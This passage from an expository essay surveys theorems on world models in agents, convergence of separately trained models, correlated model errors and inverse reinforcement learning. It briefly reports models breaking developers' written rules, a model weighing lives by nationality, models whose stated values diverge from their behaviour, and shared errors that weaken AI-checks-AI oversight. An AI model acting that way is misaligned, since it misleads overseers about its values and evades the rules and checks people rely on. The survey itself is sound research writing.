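$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\times P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

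### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time, and that the agent can always come back and try again. To achieve its goal, the agent must first press one of two buttons and then pull the lever 25 times. If it pressed red, the door must open at most *k* times. If it pressed blue, the door must open more than *k* times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its choice of button is a bet on whether the door will open more than *k* times.

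| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Button an agent with *δ* = 0.1 must press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.81 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.66 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Either |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Red |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Red |

A perfect agent switches from blue to red at *k* = 7, and 7/25 = 0.28 is close to the true value of 0.3. An agent with *δ* = 0.1 can make the wrong bet only where the two chances are nearly equal, so it switches at 7 or 8. Even an agent with *δ* = 0.5 has to switch at 6, 7 or 8. An outsider who knows the goals can therefore estimate *P* by asking which button the agent would press for each *k*, without watching it pull the lever.

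Now suppose the agent believes that the lever works 60 per cent of the time. At *k* = 10 it will be 97 per cent sure that the door will open more than ten times, so it will press blue. It will succeed about one time in ten, whereas pressing red would have succeeded nine times in ten. Each value of *k* is a separate check on the same belief, and a belief far enough from the truth must fail at least one.

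With *P̂* for the estimate, the general result is

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The lever goal has *n* = 51 steps, one for the button and two for each attempt (getting to the lever and pulling it, then getting the required outcome). With *δ* = 0.1 and *P* = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.105. Longer goals can make up for a poor success rate. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if it does so on every goal of up to 451 steps.

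For *P* = 0.01 the bound is about 0.021, which is twice the true value. An agent could therefore meet a demanding standard on short goals and still be badly wrong about how often a rare event happens, such as a pump bursting. If the door opened only once in a hundred pulls, the best bet would be red for every *k*, because 25 pulls would probably produce no openings. The same bets would be best if the door never opened or opened 2.7 per cent of the time. The agent would have to succeed at goals of about 880 steps to bring the bound down to half the true value.

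The theorem is stated for every goal of up to *n* steps, an astronomical number of goals, but the proof uses only about *n* of them for each probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler goals are enough. Red now means that the next pull opens the door, and blue means that the next *r* pulls all fail. With *P* = 0.3, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.343, and of four, 0.240. A perfect agent therefore bets on three failures but not on four, and these two choices are enough to place *P* between 0.276 and 0.318.

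Richens and colleagues tested their method on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents explored it at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, estimated the probabilities from what happened, and planned with those estimates. A program then estimated the same probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table gives the program's average error.

| Steps of exploration | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
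|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For the agents with the least experience, longer goals barely reduced the error, probably because the program was by then recovering the agents' own mistaken estimates. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. But the researchers had built a world model into each agent, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, not whether ordinary training would produce one.

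### When only the next step counts

If all of an agent's goals are states it must reach with its next action, it needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. When one lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, the agent should pull the first, just as it should if the figures were 90 and 80.

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent chooses perfectly for every goal of this kind, its choices are compatible with any value of any given *P* from 0 to 1. The proof uses a world where all actions have the same effects. All choices are then equally good whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value of *P*.

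An agent may have a good world model, but it doesn't need one to get a perfect record on immediate results, no matter how many tests of that kind it takes. The taxi and orbit networks were also trained one step at a time, but the theorem doesn't apply to them directly because their task was to continue a sequence rather than bring about a chosen state.

### What success leaves open about causes

A warning light and a pump fault in a factory might always appear together, and an agent there might have no action that affects one without the other. The fault may switch on the light, or a short circuit in the light may stop the pump. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so the agent can succeed at every goal in the factory without knowing which causes which. It will need to know which causes which if someone changes the light alone, for example by removing the bulb.

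In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two results together that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For the argument about channels, this means a long list of tasks in one unchanging environment may leave some causal beliefs untested, while a few well-chosen changes to the environment could test them.

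*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that other causal questions can't be answered even with perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with a drug and 50% without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent recovery in every patient who would otherwise have recovered. An agent would make the same predictions about new patients in both cases, but a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it only in the first case.

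### Agents that choose at random or sometimes fail

The 2025 theorem applies only to agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and never do badly on any goal within their range. Real systems often choose partly at random, and most fail outright at some goal.

A weaker version of the result holds for agents that randomize. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the red and blue buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we can learn nothing about the lever from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires *δ* to be below one half. His bound for agents that randomize is also looser: with *n* = 51, *δ* = 0.1 and *P* = 0.5, it is about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

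Nayebi also replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret. He treats each goal as a bet between two outcomes. If the likelier outcome has a probability of ½ + *m*, and the agent bets on the other one with probability *w*, its regret is

$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

When the likelier outcome has an 80 per cent chance, betting the wrong way one time in ten gives a regret of 0.075. When it has a 51 per cent chance, betting the wrong way every time gives a regret of only about 0.04. An agent with low average regret must therefore be right about most bets with lopsided odds, but hardly needs to be right about the close ones.

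The guarantee is also an average over transitions, so an agent can be far off on a few if it is accurate on the rest, and those few may be the ones that matter to someone. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the observation that general agents do not perform equally well on all tasks. It gives guarantees for single transitions, using sets of goals that isolate one transition at a time. That seems more useful to someone who needs to know whether a system understands a particular pump.

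### Worlds the agent can only partly see

Cifuentes proves that his version of the theorem holds even if the agent can't tell any state from any other. This is possible because the lever goal has no time limit, so a blind agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it 25 times, without knowing that it has. The only thing the agent has to know is roughly how often the lever works, which it needs in order to choose the button.

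The result depends on defining goals by the true state of the world, so whoever scores the agent must see more than the agent does. If the goals mention only what the agent observes, the agent can score perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes also suspects that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry, since wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

Nayebi considers goals that concern only observations. Two worlds are observationally equivalent if, after any series of actions, every observation has the same probability in both. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green with equal probability. In one world a single hidden mechanism tosses a coin before each flash, and in another two hidden mechanisms take turns tossing it. No action can distinguish the two worlds, so no amount of success shows that the agent models the right one. Newton's law was a less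 severe case, because more precise instruments could eventually distinguish it from Einstein's theory.

What success can require is accurate prediction of observations. Even here the choice of test matters, since an agent that always bets on the likelier outcome makes the same bet whether the chance is 60 or 90 per cent. Nayebi proves that two worlds can have the same best bet on every such test and still differ in their probabilities. His remedy is to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the event to a 70 per cent lottery but not to an 80 per cent one, it must put the chance of the event somewhere between them. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of *δ̄*, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

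$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

Ten lotteries and no regret give a typical error of at most 0.05, and an average regret of just 0.01 raises this to 0.15.

### What the agent has to remember

An agent that can't see everything may have to rely on memory. Suppose two pasts lead to situations that look identical, but a certain event has an 80 per cent chance after one and a 20 per cent chance after the other. If the agent's memory is the same in both situations, it has to bet the same way in both. By Nayebi's formula, its average regret over the two is then at least 0.375. An agent with lower average regret must therefore have a memory that differs between the two pasts.

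*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that move between environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments require different actions in places that look the same, a nearly optimal agent's memory there must differ between the two environments. Where the same action works in both, the agent does not need to know which environment it is in.

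They tested this in a small grid called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the cases the up and down controls are swapped. An agent that always committed to one arm would succeed half the time.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Memory (three designs) | 0.75 to 0.88 |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 1.00 |
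| Memory, and told whether the controls are swapped | 0.78 |

The agent without memory did worse than chance because training pushed it in opposite directions at the fork, and it often wavered there until time ran out. In the last row, one of the agents with memory reached only 0.78 even when it was given the answer, which suggests that these agents fell short of 1.00 partly because they were harder to train.

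Yamin and colleagues then checked whether a simple classifier could tell from an agent's internal state if the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, its accuracy was no better than chance, because the corridor gives no clue. Once an agent had tried an arm and returned, the accuracy was between 97 and 100 per cent for the agents with memory, but still 50 per cent for the one without. For one of the agents with memory, a second program used the internal state to predict the effect of the next move at the fork. It was wrong 17 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common result was wrong 46 per cent of the time. The theorem behind this last test also assumes that the memory holds enough to estimate how well each action would serve a further set of goals, and success at the original goals doesn't guarantee this.

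### Competence as an assumption

These theorems all assume an agent that already succeeds. None of them shows that training will produce such an agent, or that a system with false beliefs will lose them as training continues. Richens and colleagues also draw a pessimistic conclusion. Training an agent to be reliably good at long and varied goals in an environment is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that environment, so if the model is too hard to learn, no agent can be reliably good at those goals. Like most of the taxi networks, a real system may do well on the tasks its developers chose without coming close to the breadth of success that the theorem requires.

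The theorem also assumes an easier world than the real one. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can always return to the same state and try again, so no mistake is final. The bets about the lever depend on 25 attempts under identical conditions, but an event like a financial crisis can't be repeated that way.

The theorem also does not specify what form the world model takes inside the agent. The method infers probabilities from the agent's choices, so it would find the same ones in an agent that plans with a single map and in one that follows thousands of separate rules. This partly answers the worry that a learner might have no unified model to correct, because rules that together let an agent succeed at enough different goals contain the information that a map would.

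The agent in these proofs is given each goal, and anyone interpreting its choices has to know what that goal was. (Methods for inferring goals from behaviour usually assume that the world model is known.) An agent that wants the door open and one that wants it shut would both need to know how often the lever works, so proving that an agent knows this can't show which outcome it wants.

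## Do separately trained models converge on the same beliefs and values?

Comparing models that different teams trained separately is another way to test the argument about channels. If the world corrects beliefs, these models should develop similar beliefs even when they learn from different kinds of data, because all the data come from the same world. The argument gives no reason to expect the same convergence in values, but models could still end up with the same values if their sources of feedback had the same errors.

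### Photographs and captions

A photograph and a written caption are two sources of information about the same scene. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn only from images and others only from text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that the networks are recovering the things that cast them.

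A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether both place the same items close together and the same items far apart. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the hundredth number in one network's list doesn't correspond to the hundredth in the other's.

Take a photograph of a husky and its caption. Suppose the three photographs that an image network places nearest to the husky show a wolf, a malamute and a fox, while the three captions that a language network places nearest describe a malamute, a wolf and a sledge. The networks share two neighbours out of three, so the husky scores 2/3. In general, item *i* scores

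$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}^{\text{image}}_k(i)\cap \mathcal{N}^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k}$$

where each $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of the *k* items nearest to *i* in one network. The score for the two networks is the average over all items.

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, measuring how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. Language models that predicted text better agreed more closely with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike.

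Their main explanation resembles the argument about channels. The more tasks a representation has to support, the fewer representations are good enough, so models that can do many tasks have less room to differ. They add that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, such a network makes the similarity of *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

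$$\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}$$

If thunder occurs in 1 per cent of all moments but in half of the moments near a flash of lightning, it is 50 times as common near lightning as it is overall. A sound recording and a written diary that both captured every event perfectly would contain that same ratio, so networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. The proof doesn't account for how much real photographs and captions leave out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a caption can't convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph.

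### Correcting the measure

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of agreement give larger networks higher scores even when the networks don't agree more. One cause is width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. When a network uses thousands of numbers to describe about a thousand items, some of the patterns in them will match another network's by chance. The other cause is depth. Each layer of a network has its own representation, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match improves even if the networks have nothing in common.

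Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer go with the right pictures, and then repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If 95 per cent of the shuffled scores fall below *τ*, a real score *s* becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

With a *τ* of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For linear CKA, which compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reached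 a similar result by also requiring the shared neighbours to lie at nearly the same distance in both models, which reduced agreement to between 5 and 6 per cent.

One weakness of the nearest-neighbour result is that it used only 1,024 captioned images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. In the small collection, the closest match to a picture of a particular car might be any other vehicle, and both models may match the car to that vehicle because nothing closer is available. In the large one, the vision model's closest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's can be a caption about the same make of car. The score for ten neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008.

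Larger collections don't make this drop inevitable, since pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in them. Vision and language models also kept their level of agreement when the researchers compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Vision and language models evidently share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. More detailed captions raised agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail can't be the whole reason.

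Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend when ability is measured by reasoning and general knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attributed much of this to the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. For 21 language models, they compared scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with each model's agreement with a vision model. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 on careful descriptions that people wrote for the purpose, and still 0.59 when those descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with agreement. They used only 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their trend concerns broad categories and is compatible with the collapse in fine detail.

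Researchers can also test whether one model can use another's representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly lines up the directions in a language model with those in a vision model. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a model that handles both images and text, which then reported a different object in that region. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the transferred direction changed what the second model did. But the second model also learned from text, so its agreement with the text-only model may be due less to what it learned from images.

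The case for a shared world model is therefore reasonable for broad categories, such as dogs and vehicles, and weak for anything finer.

### Shared wrong answers

Models can agree about which things are similar and still be wrong, just as several laboratories once agreed on a false speed of light. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models' representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. It also found that untrained networks with random weights resembled each other more than trained ones did, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a similarity measure called CKA. A network's size can inflate CKA scores, so this result may reflect the measure as much as the networks.

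Questions with known answers allow a cleaner test. If two models both answer correctly, the truth is enough to explain why they agree, but if they choose the same wrong answer, something else must explain their agreement.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have given 33 per cent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of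 the time.

Models shared more of their mistakes if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were more accurate. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 74 per cent.

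Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that removes the agreement to be expected from accuracy alone:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*ₒᵦₛ is how often the models agree and *c*ₑₓₚ is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions should agree on about 65 per cent of them by chance. If they agree on 79 per cent, *κ* is 0.39. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty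 doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Better models can make fewer shared mistakes in total even when those mistakes are a larger share of their errors. Suppose that two weak models are both wrong on 30 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong answer on half of those, while two strong ones are both wrong on 10 per cent and choose the same wrong answer on 70 per cent of those. Shared mistakes then fall from 15 per cent of all questions to 7 per cent. In the earlier formula for channels, this happens when training lowers *p*, the chance that a single channel misses an error, faster than *q*, the chance of an error common to all. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert advice, builds on this assumption. If it holds, training corrects beliefs, as the argument claims, while a second model becomes less useful for catching the first one's mistakes.

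Developers have since replaced most of the models in these two studies, but later tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies when they judge other models' answers.

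Forecasts give an idea of how much a second or third opinion is worth. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. If *m* forecasters are equally good and their errors have correlation *r*, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent forecasters would. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters usually have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, although that range comes from other research on other questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone puts all the forecasts out in the same direction.

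Some shared wrong answers may also come from the tests rather than from similarities between the models. Test writers include tempting wrong options, so even models with nothing in common would not choose among them at random. And if the answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. Such questions would make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improved. Neither effect seems likely to account for the whole pattern, since models from the same company agree more than others on the same questions.

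### Preferences between outcomes

To make a similar comparison for values, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred and could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ* so as to fit the choices as well as possible:

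$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to a given point. If two outcomes have utilities 1 and 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should prefer the first about 76 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. More capable models also had more similar utilities, whichever company had made them. This seems to count against the argument about channels, because it suggests that something is pulling values together as well as beliefs. But some of the values would be hard to defend. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If models are converging on preferences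 like that, it is more likely because they share an error than because they have all discovered the right values.

Critics doubt that the choices reveal values, since a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't express indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate lives in the same countries on two scales. GPT-4o ranked nationalities on a four-point scale with no middle, but consistently valued them all equally on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and included "equal preference" and "depends" as answers, and the models chose one of these between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. Comparing the two scales can't settle which of GPT-4o's results is right, because the equal rating might be the answer that developers have taught it to give, and the ranking might be closer to how it would act.

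Tests of behaviour address that more directly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced choices with seven recent models. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the held-out choices, so the rankings are consistent, but the outcomes a model ranked highly did not work as incentives for it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment setting. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a study in which models stated nearly identical values, far more alike than people's, but often did not behave accordingly.

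Models also differ more when two things they have learned to favour come into conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on over 300,000 such conflicts. Models from different companies systematically set different priorities, even though their developers had trained them towards similar objectives. Where the models disagreed most, they also broke their developers' written rules 5 to 13 times as often. So models may generally rank outcomes in much the same way and still disagree about a particular request that is both useful and risky.

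### Why models might agree

Separately trained models may agree because they share a target, which for beliefs is the world. The best evidence for this comes from comparing vision and language models, because their training data differ so much. Even these data aren't independent, since people choose what to photograph and then write the captions. A shared target also can't explain why models choose the same wrong answers.

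If models converge on the same values, they are more plausibly converging on what people say they value, which they can learn from text. Capable models might instead be discovering a moral truth, but that is hard to reconcile with models that value lives differently by nationality. A model that has to choose between "A" and "B" may give the answer it expects people to approve of, whether or not it cares about the outcome. This fits the failure of the incentives rather well, though nobody has shown that it is the cause.

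Shared training text is another possible explanation, and the one Mazeika and colleagues favour for the similar utilities. It would also explain why models from different companies and with different architectures make the same factual mistakes, because companies collect much of the same internet text. If a popular website gets a date wrong, several models may learn the error. Goel and colleagues report that using the alternative Mamba architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive, which suggests that the shared mistakes come from the data. *Three Ceilings* cites an audit that traced similar behaviour to shared text, to training one model on another's outputs, and to similar alignment methods.

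Those methods belong to post-training, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The trend towards similar mistakes is stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training adds to it. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which found that 105 models tend to give the same answers, discusses a study of two model families whose developers published copies from each stage of training. According to that study, training on example answers brings out and amplifies a convergence that is already there. Post-training can also push models apart, and the different priorities of the twelve leading models probably come partly from their developers' choices.

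Shared text and shared post-training seem enough to explain whatever agreement there is in values. The world must explain some of the agreement in beliefs, or models would not become more accurate as they became more alike. None of these studies changed one cause while holding the others fixed. Doing so would require training several models on texts with no sources in common, giving them all the same post-training, and checking which agreements survived. If the world leads models to the same correct answers, that agreement should survive. Shared mistakes should become rarer if they come from shared text.

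## Inferring a person's values from choices in several settings

A person's values are facts about them, so independent measurements might establish those values as they established the number of molecules. The person's choices in different settings are the obvious measurements to try. A wrong guess about what someone wants may predict their choices in one setting but should fail in another.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for making such guesses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and a program learns by trial and error how to collect the most reward. The inverse method works back from someone's behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 2000, although economists had worked on similar problems since the 1970s.

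An estimate of the reward can predict choices in conditions nobody has observed, which a record of behaviour alone can't do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it. Past sales therefore couldn't show how Danes would respond to a lower tax. Economists estimated what buyers wanted from a car and simulated their choices under different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

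### Why one setting is not enough

Suppose a man spends each day either at home or at a gym, and every evening he books one of the two for the next day. Booking the gym may be rewarding in itself, perhaps because it makes him feel virtuous, and a day there may be pleasant or unpleasant. Tomorrow's reward counts half as much for him as today's. He chooses slightly at random, and the observer knows the probabilities. If one option is better by 1 unit, he takes it 73 per cent of the time.

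The observer sees him book the gym on 73 per cent of evenings, wherever he has spent the day. The table shows three rewards that would produce this behaviour. Its last column describes a second setting, in which the booking system has broken down and he knows that a coin toss decides where he goes, whatever he books.

| Reward for booking the gym | Reward for a day there | Books the gym, system working | Books the gym, coin decides |
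|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | −2 | 73% | 88% |

While the system works, the man's behavior can't show whether he enjoys the gym or hates it but loves to book it. Any other pair of numbers also fits if the first plus half the second equals 1. Once a coin decides where he goes, only the reward for booking affects his choice, so his choices distinguish the three cases.

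Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the general result. Take any function *v* at all, and the reward

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

will produce exactly the observed behaviour. Here *π*(*a*|*s*) is the observed chance of action *a* in state *s*, *λ* measures how random the choices are, *γ* is the weight on the next step (one half for the gym-goer), and *T* is the chance that the action leads to state *s′*. The function *v* then turns out to be the value of being in each state, counting everything that is likely to follow. The trouble is that a choice reflects the immediate reward and the value of what comes later, added together, and behaviour in one setting reveals only the sum.

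Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With two states and two actions in each, there are four unknown rewards, but the observer learns only two independent probabilities, one for each state, so two numbers remain free. One is a constant added to every reward, which doesn't change any choices, and the other is the trade-off in the table.

Cao and colleagues also prove that two settings are enough to fix the reward, apart from that harmless constant, if they differ in the right way. The second setting can change where actions lead, as the coin does, or how much the person cares about the future. A slight difference is enough in principle but of little use in practice. If the coin decided only one day in ten, the man who enjoys the gym would book it 71 per cent of the time and the man who enjoys only booking would book it 73 per cent of the time, so it would take about 2,000 evenings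 to tell them apart with any confidence.

An earlier paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), deals with agents that always take the best option. Some of the uncertainty about such an agent's rewards is only a matter of units, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The rest comes from running too few experiments. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like a square *y* that lies on the way. Moving the walls changes the distances to the two squares, which settles the question. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* at most four, it likes both, and the distances show roughly how much.

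An experimenter with complete control over the surroundings could find all the rewards quickly. The experimenter pairs off the states and makes the agent choose one from each pair, which eliminates half the candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. The agent then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst, much like Nayebi's lotteries for beliefs, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches. For 100 states, about 21 settings would determine every reward to within 1 per cent of the range, and 10,000 states would need only about 35.

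Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has such control over a real agent's world. They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. The best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5 on its worst square.

So far, the argument about channels applies to values much as it does to beliefs. A false guess about a person's values that fits their choices in one setting fails in another, provided the settings differ in a way that matters. The method also works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is its largest published use, in Google Maps, where researchers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Navigation is probably a favourable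 case, because people make similar trips under many conditions and have little reason to choose a route they don't want.

### When the person's errors are unknown

The observer of the gym-goer knew exactly how random his choices were and how he weighed the future. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without such knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including forgetfulness, false beliefs and poor self-control. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour *π*:

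$$p(R)=\pi$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. For any behaviour and any reward whatever, some planner connects them.

The man in the first row of the table gets a reward of 1 from booking the gym. Suppose a second man gets −1 from booking it, but his planner favours the worse option as strongly as the first man's favours the better. Both book the gym 73 per cent of the time, whether or not the system is working. Observing more settings separated the three rows of the table, but it cannot separate these two men, because reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged in every setting.

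An AI trying to help such a person has no safe compromise either. Suppose it must press one of two buttons, worth 1 and −1 to the person, and can't tell which is which. Pressing the wrong one leaves the person 2 short of the best result, and tossing a coin leaves them 1 short on average, half the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem to show that in general, whatever the AI does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes this shortfall, called regret, at least half of the worst possible.

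Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not reliably rule out absurd explanations such as the man with reversed wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs are barely longer than that description. In one, the person wants nothing and just acts this way. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants, in each situation, to do exactly what they do.

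A sensible account of a person must contain more information than an absurd one. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this effect as an error must include the effect's size for each kind of purchase, and people have hundreds of such biases. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the sensible account to be longer than the absurd ones, though they don't prove it. Their conclusion also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account has the shortest code.

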